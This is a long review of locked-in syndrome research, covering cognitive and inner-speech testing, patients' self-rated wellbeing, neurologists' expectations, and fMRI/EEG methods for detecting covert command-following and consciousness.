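In *Neuropsychological testing in the locked-in syndrome*, Schnakers, Majerus and Van Eeckhout dealt with this by having their ten healthy volunteers answer with their eyes as well. The study used all four of these tests, along with others for language and attention to sounds. Its five patients, aged 24 to 57, had been locked in for three to six years. Most of the patients' scores were in the normal range.

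Having the volunteers answer by eye makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't account for patients' bad eyesight. *Evaluation of the visual function of patients with locked-in syndrome* (2016) describes 13 patients whose average visual acuity was 20/60, meaning they had to be 20 feet away to see what most people can see at 60. Six of them saw double, and six had involuntary eye movements that make the world seem to shake. Someone with these problems could do badly on a picture test despite having an excellent memory.

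### Do brainstem strokes affect thinking?

In 1982 Stefano Cappa and Luigi Vignolo reported on a patient who had been locked in for 12 years. According to Gosseries and colleagues, this patient performed normally on tests of language, arithmetic, spatial orientation and telling left from right. Gosseries and colleagues also describe two patients whom Philippe Allain and colleagues tested two and three years after a clot in the basilar artery. Neither had impaired language, memory or intellect.

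These cases show that someone can keep a normal intellect through years of almost total paralysis, but not how common this is. In 2008, Schnakers's team published a larger study of ten patients, one to six years after their injuries. All ten had normal verbal intelligence, but five did badly on at least one test. Three of the five also had damage to the cortex or thalamus, which could explain this. The other two showed only some weakness or tiredness on one or two tasks. The team also tested, at two, six and 16 months after injury, a patient with damage only to the brainstem, and found good cognitive abilities from six months. They concluded that people can recover fully intact cognition after a pure brainstem injury, and that damage elsewhere in the brain is the most likely cause of any lasting problems.

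Marc Rousseaux and colleagues (2009) had less encouraging results. They designed a 19-part test that needed only "yes" or "no" answers, and gave it to nine patients locked in by brainstem strokes, seven patients with damage to the frontal or temporal lobes, and 16 healthy people. As a group, the locked-in patients had significant difficulty with recognising sounds, understanding complex sentences, remembering visual layouts after a delay, mental arithmetic and problem solving. The patients with frontal or temporal damage did worse still.

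Four of the nine locked-in patients had problems in at least three of the test's 19 parts. Some failures will occur by chance. If one healthy person in 20 fails each part, and the parts are independent, about 7% of healthy people will fail three or more, which is fewer than one person in a group of nine. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all four patients' results, but this calculation is rough because people who fail one part are probably more likely to fail others.

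The two teams disagree about what caused the patients' cognitive problems. Rousseaux's team found no link between the problems and any particular site of damage, whereas Schnakers's team attributed most of them to damage outside the brainstem. Neither team had enough patients to settle the question. Three patients had both damage outside the brainstem and low scores. The damage may have caused the low scores, but the overlap could also be coincidence.

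In *Cognitive impairments in the locked-in syndrome* (2005), Peter New and Shane Thomas followed a previously healthy man in his early thirties whose stroke had damaged only the pons, affecting both its front and the tegmentum. Six months later he processed information slowly and had moderate difficulty with planning and with making sense of what he saw, along with milder problems with attention and learning new verbal information. Most of his abilities continued to improve for at least two years. Testing him only once could therefore have missed either his early impairments or the extent of his later recovery.

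Research on people with less severe strokes also suggests that the brainstem matters for thinking. Fu, Lu and colleagues (2017) compared 34 patients who had damage only to the brainstem with 26 healthy people and found mild cognitive impairment in the patients (*A Clinical Research Study of Cognitive Dysfunction and Affective Impairment after Isolated Brainstem Stroke*). *Fronto–Cerebellar Diaschisis and Cognitive Dysfunction after Pontine Stroke* cites a study of the first days after a stroke, in which 43% of patients with damage to the brainstem or cerebellum had cognitive impairment, compared with 74% of those with damage to the cortex.

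This has a plausible mechanism. The front of the pons contains relay cells that connect the cortex to the cerebellum, as well as the fibres that control movement. Losing those connections could make distant areas less active without killing any of their cells, an effect called diaschisis. A "pure pontine" stroke, which kills tissue only in the pons, may therefore still affect other parts of the brain.

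The deficits are mostly modest, but trouble with complex sentences could affect how a patient answers. A question like "You don't want us to stop the treatment, do you?" is hard to answer with a blink even for someone who understands it perfectly. A doctor asking about something important should use short questions and also ask the opposite of each one.

### Inner speech without a working mouth

In the early twentieth century, the behaviourist John B. Watson proposed that thinking consists largely of tiny movements of the speech muscles. If he was right, a person with no control over those muscles should have great trouble thinking.

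In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with curare, a drug that blocks the signals from nerves to muscles, while they kept him breathing artificially. He later reported that he had been clear-headed throughout and remembered what had happened. The experiment counts strongly against the idea that thought requires muscle movement, but it was brief, relied on Smith's memory and didn't test inner speech specifically.

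Asking a patient "Do you talk to yourself in your head?" is a start, but people can be wrong about their own minds, so psychologists have looked for tasks that people do differently when they use inner speech. One is to judge silently whether two written words rhyme. "Bear" rhymes with "chair" but not with "year", so the reader has to work out how the words sound instead of comparing their spellings.

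The other tests use short-term memory. People find it harder to remember the letters B, D, P, T and V in order than F, H, Q, R and Y, because the names of the first five sound alike. When the letters appear only in writing, this sound-similarity effect implies that the reader has converted them into sounds. People also remember fewer long words than short ones. The psychologist Alan Baddeley explained this word-length effect by comparing memory to a loop of tape. In his account, a word fades within about two seconds unless the person silently repeats it, and people can repeat fewer long words in that time.

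When healthy people repeat an irrelevant word such as "the" aloud, the word-length effect largely disappears. The similarity effect also largely disappears for written lists, but not for spoken ones, because spoken words already reach memory as sounds. Both findings suggest that the effects depend on silently articulating the words. An anarthric patient who still shows them is probably using inner speech.

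Baddeley and Barbara Wilson reported in 1985 that their main patient, known as GB, could not speak but otherwise had normal language. Sound similarity and word length affected his memory much as they do in healthy people, and he could judge the sounds of written words. Other patients with severe speech impairments gave broadly similar results. Baddeley and Wilson concluded that inner speech does not depend on the muscles used for speaking aloud.

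Later results were less uniform. Vallar and Cappa (1987) and Cubelli and Nichelli (1992) also tested anarthric patients, and did not find every sign of silent rehearsal in all of them. Cubelli and Nichelli compared a locked-in patient with a patient left speechless by damage to the cortex on both sides, and concluded that the two injuries affect silent articulation differently. The difference would make sense if inner speech uses the cortex's plan for saying a word but not the nerve pathway that carries the plan to the mouth. A stroke in the pons cuts the pathway, whereas damage to the cortex can destroy the plan.

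But a missing word-length effect is hard to interpret, because a patient might remember the words by picturing them instead of rehearsing them. The effect can also appear without rehearsal. If a patient has to spell out each answer, long words take longer, which leaves more time to forget the rest of the list. Some psychologists now doubt that the effect reflects rehearsal even in healthy people, because short words tend to resemble more words than long ones do, and this may make them easier to remember. Rhyme judgement avoids these problems, since the patient has little to remember and only has to answer "yes" or "no".

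GB had years of practice at speaking before he lost his speech. In 1989 Dorothy Bishop and Jane Robson described people who had been unable to speak from birth but whose short-term memory and rhyme judgement were unimpaired. A person can apparently learn to handle the sounds of words internally without ever having spoken.

But inner speech is a use of language, so none of this shows whether people can think without language. Aphasia provides a better test because it may take away inner speech too.

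### Faces and imagined movements

Locked-in patients also cannot smile or frown on purpose. Some psychologists think that people recognise expressions partly by imitating them, often too faintly for anyone to notice. Francesca Pistoia and colleagues, including Conson, Trojano and Grossi, tested this in *Impaired conscious recognition of negative facial expressions in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2010). Patients with damage to the front of the pons and complete paralysis of voluntary facial movement had difficulty identifying emotions in pictures of faces, but only when the expressions were negative. The team concluded that voluntary mimicry plays a crucial part in consciously recognising what other people feel.

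That conclusion seems too strong. Happiness is usually the easiest expression to recognise, because a smile looks unlike the other expressions, whereas people often confuse fear with surprise and anger with disgust. Any general problem, such as double vision or poor concentration, might therefore affect recognition of negative expressions first. Patients with similar eyesight and brain damage who can still move their faces would make a better comparison than healthy people.

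People with Moebius syndrome, who are born with paralysed faces, provide evidence against the mimicry theory. Kathleen Rives Bogart and David Matsumoto tested 37 of them in 2010 and found that they recognised expressions about as well as other people. But they could have learned another method in childhood, whereas an adult who suddenly loses facial movement would not have had time to learn one. Mimicry may therefore be unnecessary for some people but still help those who are used to relying on it.

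Massimiliano Conson and colleagues also studied whether locked-in patients can imagine moving. In a common test, people see a picture of a hand turned at an angle and decide whether it is a left or a right hand. Healthy people take longer over positions that would be awkward for their own hand, which suggests that they imagine moving it to find the answer. In 2008 Conson's team reported a selective defect in this kind of imagery in locked-in patients. In another study, patients could recognise parts of the body but had difficulty manipulating them mentally.

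It is unclear whether the patients lost this ability because they could no longer move or because the stroke damaged something that imagined movement requires. If disuse is the cause, patients who have been paralysed for longer should do worse, and people paralysed by a spinal injury, whose brains are intact, should also have some difficulty. If brain damage is the cause, the deficit should be present soon after the stroke and depend on where the damage is. Researchers would have to test patients repeatedly from the first weeks after the stroke to distinguish the two explanations.

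Either way, a fully conscious person may be bad at imagining a movement. Such a patient could understand the instruction in an awareness test based on imagined movement, try to follow it, and still fail.

### How locked-in people rate their own lives

In *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) asked patients how they felt about life with locked-in syndrome, which healthy people often assume must be unbearable. In January 2008 they wrote to 168 members of the French association that Bauby had founded. Ninety-one (54%) replied, but 26 of them skipped key questions about their quality of life, so the analysis covered 65.

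The patients rated their present lives on a scale from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before they became locked in. This scale avoids a common problem in such surveys, that people with severe disabilities compare themselves only with others in the same situation. A rating also shows more about a patient's mind than a correct blink at the bedside, because the patient has to recall two periods of their life, compare the present with both and choose a number.

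Of the 65 patients, 47 (72%) gave a rating of zero or above, which the researchers counted as happy, and 18 (28%) gave a negative one. The median rating was +3 in the happy group and −4 in the unhappy group. Patients were more likely to be happy if they had been locked in for longer, had recovered some speech and were not anxious. Religion, income and living with a partner made no significant difference.

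These figures probably make locked-in life look better than it is. Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that the unhappiest patients may not have replied, and that members of an association may be less isolated than other patients. The patients who skipped the key questions had more pain than those who answered them. If every patient missing from the analysis was unhappy, only 47 of the 168 (28%) would have been happy. That is very unlikely, but the response rate alone can't rule it out.

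The respondents were also less disabled than the textbook description of locked-in syndrome suggests. About 55% had regained some speech, and 70% could move their limbs a little. Many needed a relative or carer to help with the questionnaire, and a patient might hesitate to tell that person that life is miserable. The researchers had asked helpers in writing not to influence the answers, but nobody checked whether they complied.

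Only four of the 59 patients (7%) who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it at the time. But 58% said they would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, including about half of the happy patients. Those happy patients may still have been sincere about their happiness, because someone can enjoy life and still not want to risk further brain damage, or may feel that a sudden death would be a good one.

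Bruno and colleagues consider two explanations for why patients who had been locked in longer were happier. People may adapt, or the unhappiest may die sooner and drop out of the sample. To distinguish these, researchers need to follow the same people over time. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, sent questionnaires to 197 people through the same association in 2007, and wrote again in 2013 to the 67 who had replied. Of the thirty patients who rated their lives both times, eleven gave a higher rating in 2013, ten the same and nine a lower one.

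The overall change was not statistically significant, so these patients' wellbeing was stable on average. They could have done most of their adapting before the study began, since in 2007 they had already been locked in for a median of about seven years. The 30 were also only 15% of the people Rousseau and colleagues originally contacted.

Patients who depended on a yes/no code gave lower ratings in 2013 than those who did not (median 2 versus 3). The difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for suicidal thoughts, but it would be surprising if communication had no effect. A patient with only a yes/no code has to wait for someone else to raise a subject. In his interview with Hordila and colleagues, the Spanish man whose wife had noticed his small movements described the day they found a working system for spelling out words as the best of his life, and he later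 wrote two books.

He also chose to move into a care home because he felt he was a burden on his wife and parents. A single wellbeing score can miss a decision like that, and it can also miss pain. In the more recent *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients said they were in pain, and most of those 25 had not told the clinical staff.

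*Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviewed 13 studies and found that patients' psychological wellbeing was mostly reasonable, and that carers and health professionals tended to rate it lower than the patients did. It also found that between 27% and 68% of patients had had thoughts of suicide or euthanasia. The 13 studies are not fully independent evidence. Bruno's and Rousseau's teams recruited through the same association within about a year of each other, so some patients probably took part in both surveys. Two of the other studies were about motor neuron disease, which, unlike a stroke, paralyses people gradually and gives them time to prepare.

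Some questionnaires build in healthy people's opinions of disability. The EQ-5D asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, and converts the answers into a score using values that researchers usually obtain from the general public. A score below zero means the state is rated worse than death. In *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation*, three of the four people followed up scored below zero. Yet three of the four said their quality of life was good, including at least two of those who scored below zero.

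### What neurologists expect

Doctors' expectations matter because doctors advise families about whether to continue treatment, often before the patient has a way to communicate. When Bruno's team asked 97 clinicians whether being locked in was worse than being in a vegetative or minimally conscious state, 66% said yes.

Kuehlmeyer, Racine and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnostic and ethical challenges in disorders of consciousness and locked-in syndrome*, surveyed 503 German neurologists, 16.4% of those they invited. Each read one of three case descriptions, chosen at random. The locked-in case was a 36-year-old man, four months after a brainstem haemorrhage. He could not move his limbs, but he consistently blinked once or twice, or looked up and down, when asked.

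Of the 164 neurologists who read about him, 154 (94%) made the right diagnosis. But they had already read that he followed commands with his eyes, which is the hardest part of the diagnosis to establish. The survey did not test how many of them would have thought to ask a silent patient to look up.

Among the 154 neurologists who recognised the syndrome, 91% would consider limiting life-sustaining treatment. The figure was almost the same for the vegetative patient (92%) and lower for the minimally conscious one (84%). The 91% includes both neurologists who would always limit treatment and those who would do so only in certain circumstances, such as when the patient did not want it. Willingness to respect a refusal is not evidence of prejudice against disabled people. Most of the neurologists were thinking of measures such as resuscitation and ventilation, and only a minority would have considered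 withdrawing food or fluids.

The neurologists' estimates of quality of life are harder to defend. On a scale from 0 to 10, their median estimate was 1 for both the locked-in man and the vegetative patient, even though 94% thought the locked-in man was aware of himself and 97% thought he had thoughts. More than a third declined to give an estimate. The French patients used a different scale and had mostly been locked in for years, so their ratings can't be compared directly with a guess about someone four months after a stroke. He might well have been miserable at that stage, but many of the French patients had presumably been through that stage too, and most of those who replied placed their present lives closer to the best period they could remember than to the worst.

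Kuehlmeyer and colleagues also asked how difficult it would be to find out what each patient wanted. The median difficulty rating was 9 out of 10 for the locked-in man, even though he could have communicated his wishes himself, and 8 for the vegetative patient, who showed no sign of understanding anything.

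## Brain recordings during spoken commands: awareness with no visible response

The locked-in people who answered questionnaires could all still signal, usually with their eyes. If a patient has no usable movement, an examiner can ask them to do a mental task, such as counting or imagining, and look for its effects in the brain. Researchers use tests like this to detect cognitive motor dissociation.

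### Counting a name

In *Detecting consciousness in a total locked-in syndrome*, Schnakers, Perrin and colleagues (2009) tested a 21-year-old woman with a clot in her basilar artery. She had come to hospital with a headache, vomiting and slurred speech, then apparently fallen into a coma. She did not open her eyes in response to any stimulus, and when examiners lifted her eyelids, her eyes did not move on request or follow anything. An MRI showed that the stroke had damaged her brainstem, cerebellum and left thalamus but not her cortex, so the team suspected total locked-in syndrome.

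The team recorded her EEG at three points on the scalp while she listened to first names through earphones. Each sequence contained her own name and seven unfamiliar ones, each repeated 15 times in random order, and lasted at least three minutes. In some sequences she was asked only to listen, while in others she was asked to count either her own name or one of the unfamiliar ones. The team measured the P3, a wave that typically peaks a third of a second or more after a sound that stands out and grows when the person is listening for that sound.

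Her P3 was larger for her own name than for the others even when she was only listening. This is poor evidence of consciousness, because sleeping people also respond differently to their own names, as did three of five patients diagnosed as vegetative in an earlier study. It is more useful to compare her responses to her name when she was only listening and when she was counting it. The sound is the same in both cases, so a purely automatic reaction should be the same too. The only intended difference is an instruction given before the sequence began. For that instruction to change her response to a name two minutes later, she would have to understand it, remember it and keep listening for the name.

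On the 49th day after the stroke, her brain response to her own name was significantly larger when she was supposed to count it. The team had found no such effect on days 25 and 39. At the rearmost electrode, the response grew only from 11.7 to 12.6 microvolts, compared with an average rise from 5.5 to 14.6 in four healthy volunteers. When she was supposed to count an unfamiliar name, the change was not significant, though it was large in every volunteer. The unfamiliar name is the better test because people notice their own names involuntarily. Schnakers and colleagues suggest that counting her own name was easier for her, or that her alertness varied.

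Luck is another possible explanation. Testing two names on three days makes six comparisons, and if each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 26%. The order of the tests may also have mattered, because listening always came first and on day 49 she counted her own name last. She could have become more alert as the session went on.

Fourteen days after that recording, she began to move a finger when asked, though not every time. She later regained enough head movement to communicate, and some strength in her left arm. A year after the stroke she went home, still dependent on others for all her daily care. Her recovery makes it more believable that she was aware on day 49, but it doesn't show when her awareness returned. The team thinks she may have been comatose at first and minimally conscious by the last recording. The case is therefore more valuable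 for its method than as proof that she was fully conscious while unable to move.

### Tennis and the rooms of a house

Adrian Owen and colleagues had published a more famous case in 2006. Their patient, according to the review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, was a 23-year-old woman who still had a diagnosis of vegetative state five months after a severe head injury. They put her in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity, and asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through the rooms of her house. She was to imagine each scene for 30 seconds and then rest.

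When healthy people imagine playing tennis, activity rises in the supplementary motor area, a part of the cortex involved in preparing movement. Imagining a walk around the house activates other areas, including the parahippocampal gyrus, which responds to places. Aubinet and colleagues describe the same two patterns in the patient.

Using two tasks helps rule out the possibility that her brain merely became more active whenever someone spoke to her. A reflexive reaction to the words of a brief instruction should also fade within a few seconds, but her activity continued for 30 seconds, until the researchers told her to rest.

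In 2010, Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues tried the same tasks with 54 patients, and five responded. In his editorial on the study, *Cogito Ergo Sum by MRI*, Ropper points out that all five had head injuries and that none of the patients whose brains had been starved of oxygen responded. He also notes that some of the responders who had been diagnosed as vegetative showed signs of minimal consciousness when the scans prompted doctors to do a second, better bedside examination.

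The team then asked one of the five to answer questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. They told him to imagine tennis for "yes" and his house for "no". His brain activity matched the right answer for five of six questions. For the sixth, the researchers could not detect a clear response of either kind.

If each of the five answers had been a coin toss, all five would have been right about once in 32 attempts. The evidence is stronger than those odds suggest, because a coin toss always gives one of two answers, while random brain activity would seldom resemble either of the two patterns, let alone five times in the periods set aside for answering.

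### Asking for a hand movement in intensive care

Moving a patient on a ventilator to a scanner is difficult and sometimes dangerous. In *Detection of Brain Activation in Unresponsive Patients with Acute Brain Injury*, Claassen, Doyle and colleagues (2019) used EEG at the bedside instead. Patients heard a request through headphones to keep opening and closing one hand, and several seconds later a request to stop. The researchers repeated this pair of requests many times for each hand.

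The researchers measured the strength of the brain's electrical rhythms in four frequency bands after each request. They trained a program on part of a patient's recording to tell "keep moving" periods from "stop moving" periods. If the program could sort the rest of the recording reliably better than chance, they counted the patient as having responded. The two requests have nearly identical wording, so hearing the word "hand" can't explain a difference in brain activity between them.

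This method is weaker than Owen's in one respect, because a program of this kind can use any consistent difference between the two periods, whereas Owen's team knew which brain areas should become active. The program might pick up a faint tensing of the muscles, which would at least be a response to the command, or a slow drift in the signal that only happens to line up with the requests.

In 2011 Damian Cruse and colleagues reported that three of 16 patients diagnosed as vegetative had followed commands on an EEG test. Two years later Andrew Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that the statistical method was flawed, because recordings made close together resemble each other whatever the patient is doing. When they allowed for this, they no longer found evidence that the three patients had followed commands. Claassen himself warned, in an article from Columbia University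 Irving Medical Center, that researchers can mistake stray signals for brain activation if they design or analyse the test badly.

Claassen's team tested 104 consecutive patients in one intensive care unit, none of whom followed spoken commands. EEG detected a brain response to the commands in 16 of them (15%), at a median of four days after the injury. Eight of these 16 (50%) followed commands before they left hospital, compared with 23 of the 88 (26%) without an EEG response. After a year, seven of the 16 (44%) could manage on their own for at least eight hours at a time, compared with 12 of 84 (14%) in the other group.

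These outcomes suggest that the test detects something real, since a meaningless signal should not predict who recovers. But they don't show that the responders were conscious on day four. A less damaged brain could be more likely both to produce the signal and to recover, even if awareness returned only after the test. The number of patients was also small, so the estimate is imprecise. The odds of a good outcome were 4.6 times as high in the responders, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 17.1.

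Near-infrared light can also be used to test patients at the bedside. It passes through the skull, and the amount that returns depends on how much oxygen the blood in the cortex carries. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* describes a trial of this method with spoken commands to move. The method detected activity in 18 of 19 healthy volunteers and in eight of 23 clinically unresponsive patients (35%). Those eight seemed more likely to follow commands within a week, but the difference was not statistically significant. The team also had to discard the recordings of 14 of the 50 patients enrolled, mostly because it is hard to get clean measurements in intensive care.

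### Six centres, 353 patients

Most of these studies came from a single hospital, but *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 353 adults tested at six specialist centres between 2006 and 2023. All had undergone the CRS-R and, within a week of it, an fMRI or EEG test in which they were asked, for example, to imagine playing tennis or to open and close a hand. Half had head injuries, and the median time since injury was about eight months.

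The team divided the patients by whether they had followed a command or said an intelligible word at the bedside. (The second group in the table also includes patients who had emerged from the minimally conscious state.)

| Tests the patient had | Responded, among those who followed no command at the bedside | Responded, among those who did |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
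| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| All patients | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |

A quarter of the 241 patients who followed no command at the bedside responded in their brain activity. Hawkins applies a figure of up to one in four to patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, which is slightly too high because the 241 included 101 patients in the minimally conscious state minus, who already showed some sign of awareness. Of those 101, 32 responded. Among the 140 in a coma or with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, 28 did, which is one in five.

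The tests also missed 69 of the 112 patients (62%) who could follow a command with their bodies. Bodien and colleagues think this is partly because the tests are harder than anything on the bedside scale. Squeezing a hand once takes a few seconds of attention, while a patient in the scanner has to imagine the same thing repeatedly for minutes. The centres also set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives. Even healthy volunteers did not always respond, with rates between 70% and 100% in the small studies the centres had used to check their methods.

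Patients who had both tests responded most often, at 46%. Bodien and colleagues infer that using both is more sensitive, which must be true to some extent because the patient gets two chances to respond. But if fMRI finds 18% of bedside-unresponsive patients and EEG finds 13%, two independent tests together should find only about 29%. The patients who got both tests, or the centres that ran them, must also have differed from the rest. Rates of cognitive motor dissociation ranged from 2% to 45% across centres. Some centres recruited consecutive patients from intensive care, while others tested people whose families had volunteered them years after an injury.

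When the same patient had both tests, the results agreed little more than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.02 to 0.04, where 0 is chance agreement. Two insensitive tests will seldom detect the same patient, even if both are valid. If 30% of patients can follow commands, and fMRI detects 31% of those and EEG 22%, with 5% false positives each, the expected kappa is only about 0.09, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The poor agreement is therefore compatible with valid tests that miss most patients who can follow commands, but also with tests that produce many false positives.

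Some of the 60 patients may have been able to follow commands with their bodies on another day. The study required only one CRS-R score, and Wannez and colleagues had found that some patients follow commands only in later sessions. Others may have been making movements too small to see, like those Cheng and colleagues looked for with a camera. In such patients, the brain recording would still have correctly detected awareness, but the apparent lack of response would have been due to a poor examination rather than an inability to act.

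Nine of 48 patients with strokes or other bleeds in or around the brain responded (19%), compared with 39 of 108 with head injuries (36%). The published figures don't separate brainstem strokes from strokes elsewhere, so they can't show how often the tests succeed in the patients who most resemble Schnakers's. Damage to the language areas would also make a response less likely, even in a patient who was aware.

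### What a positive or negative result is worth

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients who follow no command at the bedside could follow one mentally, so the probability before testing (the prior) is 30%. Suppose also that the test detects 38% of patients who can follow commands (its sensitivity), as it did in patients who followed them at the bedside, and gives a negative result for 95% of those who can't (its specificity). The specificity is an assumption, because nobody can identify patients who definitely aren't following commands mentally.

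| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can follow commands | 114 | 186 | 300 |
| Cannot | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 149 | 851 | 1,000 |

A positive result raises the probability that a patient can follow commands from 30% to about 77% (114 of 149 patients). A negative result lowers it only to about 22% (186 of 851), so it gives the family very little information.

A second negative result would lower the probability to about 15% if the two tests failed for unrelated reasons, such as the patient dozing off during one test. If the patient is deaf or cannot understand the instructions, the second test will fail for the same reason as the first and barely change the probability.

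The illustration can also be compared with real results. It predicts a positive test in 15% of patients, which happens to be the rate in Claassen's intensive care unit. But Bodien and colleagues found 25%, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for their patients. There are several ways to close the gap:

- If the sensitivity and specificity are right, about 61% of the patients could follow commands, twice the assumed share.
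- If the prior and the sensitivity are right, about 19% of the patients who cannot follow commands must test positive anyway. A positive result would then mean only a 46% chance that the patient can follow commands.
- If the prior and the specificity are right, the test must detect about 72% of covert command-followers. That would be odd, given that it detected only 38% of the people who followed commands openly.

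The data don't show which of these explanations is right, and a mixture is likely. The conclusion about negative results holds under all of them except perhaps the last, but how far to trust a positive result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. This is a good reason to repeat a positive test before telling the family, and to ask questions with known answers if the patient seems able to respond.

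All these probabilities concern the ability to follow commands, not consciousness. A patient who feels pain and hears voices but can't hold an instruction in mind belongs among the 700 who "cannot", and a correct negative result doesn't show what that patient is experiencing.

### Does following a command prove consciousness?

Owen argued that his 2006 patient had decided to cooperate, and that this decision showed she was conscious. His argument has three steps. First, her brain activity matched each instruction for 30 seconds. Second, the best explanation is that she was following the instructions on purpose. Third, nobody can follow a new instruction on purpose for that long without being conscious. Critics have disputed the second and third steps.

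Parashkev Nachev and Masud Husain objected in 2007 that the words alone might have set off the brain activity. Ropper quotes their view that it could have been "wholly automatic and unconscious". They thought Owen should have compared "imagine playing tennis" with "do not imagine playing tennis". Both sentences contain the same trigger words, so an automatic response should follow either one.

That control would be hard to use, because people told not to imagine tennis often can't help doing so. It might also fail because fMRI hardly distinguishes making a movement from holding one back, according to evidence that Nachev himself later cited in *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state* (Nachev and Hacker, 2010). A healthy, cooperative person could therefore produce similar scans for both instructions and look like an automaton.

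Owen's team replied that automatic reactions to words are brief, and that healthy volunteers did not show the activity unless they had understood the task and chosen to do it. This is good evidence about healthy brains but less conclusive about injured ones, because brain damage can release behaviour that people normally suppress. For example, some patients with damaged frontal lobes will pick up a comb and use it only because it is in front of them.

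Two later designs deal with the objection better. Claassen's requests to keep moving and to stop moving share most of their words, which is close to the control that Nachev and Husain wanted. When Monti's patient answered questions, the cue to begin was the word "answer" for both "yes" and "no", which does not suggest tennis any more than a house. To produce the right brain pattern, he had to understand the question, know the answer and remember which scene stood for it. Ropper was otherwise wary of the scans, but wrote that there were more persuasive arguments for true communication in one of Monti's patients.

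Nachev and Hacker object more broadly that a pattern of brain activity doesn't imply the mental activity that usually goes with it. In their view, researchers can safely infer the mental activity from the pattern only when they already know that the person is doing one of a few things and need to find out which. Healthy volunteers meet this condition because they can confirm afterwards that they were imagining tennis. With an unresponsive patient, researchers are still trying to find out whether she is doing anything at all. The supplementary motor area also becomes active in much the same way for many kinds of movement, so its activity isn't specific to tennis or to imagination.

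Critics are right that a single picture of an active brain region proves little, but in these experiments the activity starts, stops and changes with the instructions. A damaged supplementary motor area might be active for many reasons, but few of them would make it active for 30 seconds on request and quiet when the request is about a house. The objection leaves room for doubt about a patient scanned once, but much less about one who switches reliably between tasks over several sessions.

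Nachev and Hacker also concede that an artificial device can express a person's mental powers as well as a body can, so that someone may speak through a synthesiser as truly as with a voice. If so, a person could also answer through a scanner, and the remaining question is how many correct answers are enough. Vigand's doctors might have dismissed one blink, but they could hardly have dismissed words spelled out on a letter board. The five correct answers from Monti's patient fall somewhere between the two. Fifty correct answers, to questions whose answers the researchers didn't know at the time, would be very hard to explain as automatic responses.

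They also see no reason to suppose that an unresponsive patient must have either a normal mind or none. Someone who can follow an instruction might have lost the ability to reflect, or to remember yesterday. Ropper likewise warns that the scans provide no evidence of a stream of thought, or of despair. Owen's patient had shown only that she could probably keep up two imagined scenes, which is not enough to assume she had the memory and wit that Bauby could show by blinking.

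Klein (2017), in *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State*, rejects the second step of Owen's argument but still concludes that the responsive patients are probably conscious. He compares them to people with severe akinetic mutism, who cannot form and sustain intentions. On his account, a patient might respond to a prompt without the kind of intention that makes a response a deliberate act. Some people who recover from akinetic mutism remember having been aware, with no urge to speak or move, so a patient could lack such intentions and still be conscious.

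The 30-second tasks pose a difficulty for Klein because a person who can't maintain an intention should stop imagining tennis soon after the instruction. He could reply that the instruction is enough to keep such a simple activity going for half a minute, until the next prompt. A better test would remove the prompting. Researchers could ask a patient to choose freely which scene to imagine, or to switch from one to the other after silently counting to ten. A patient who switched at the right moment without a cue would be acting on her own intention. If she could only react to prompts, the first scene should continue or fade.

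The disagreement between Owen and Klein matters more for how to treat patients than for whether they have experiences. If a patient's "yes" isn't backed by an intention, a doctor can't treat it as consent. *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*, a commentary on Klein's paper, goes further and questions whether the evidence supports giving these patients the moral status people usually give to conscious beings, even if they are conscious in some way. That seems hasty if the patients can suffer, because a being with no plans can still be in pain, and most people think its pain matters.

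The last step of Owen's argument, from following a command to being conscious, bears most directly on experience. Nachev and Hacker mention seizures in which people do complicated things without awareness. Such a person may fumble with buttons or walk about. But people in these seizures generally stop responding to new requests, and doctors treat that failure as a sign of impaired awareness. This is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a person who does respond is aware. Laboratory studies show that signals people don't consciously see can trigger responses they have already prepared, though those people were conscious when they learned the task. A clear counterexample would be someone who took in an unfamiliar instruction without consciousness, carried it out for half a minute, and then did the same with a different one. No healthy person is known to do this. An injured brain might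 be able to, but the same possibility would then apply to patients who squeeze a hand on request, and few neurologists would call them unconscious.

Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne argued in 2010 that the debate gives too much weight to commands. They thought the imagery results suggested, but didn't prove, that some patients with a vegetative diagnosis were conscious. They mainly objected that a test based on commands can't show whether patients who fail it are conscious. They proposed treating consciousness as a natural kind, like water or gold. People recognised water by its look and taste long before they knew its composition, which they could then use to identify water they couldn't taste. Similarly, scientists could identify the abilities and brain responses that occur together in people who are clearly conscious, look for whatever underlies them, and then check how much of the cluster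 an unresponsive patient has. Bayne and Shea (2021) defend this strategy against several objections.

The strategy is hard to apply to patients with brain damage, which tends to separate abilities that go together in healthy people. A patient might have only some of these abilities, and studying healthy people wouldn't show which ones matter. If the abilities have a single underlying cause, researchers could look for it directly, but they haven't yet agreed on what it is.

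The approach is attractive because it could reach patients whom spoken commands cannot. Rohaut and Raimondo describe a person with total locked-in syndrome who could not hear, see or move. Such a patient would fail to imagine tennis on command because they could not hear the instruction.

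## Brain-computer interfaces: communication without movement

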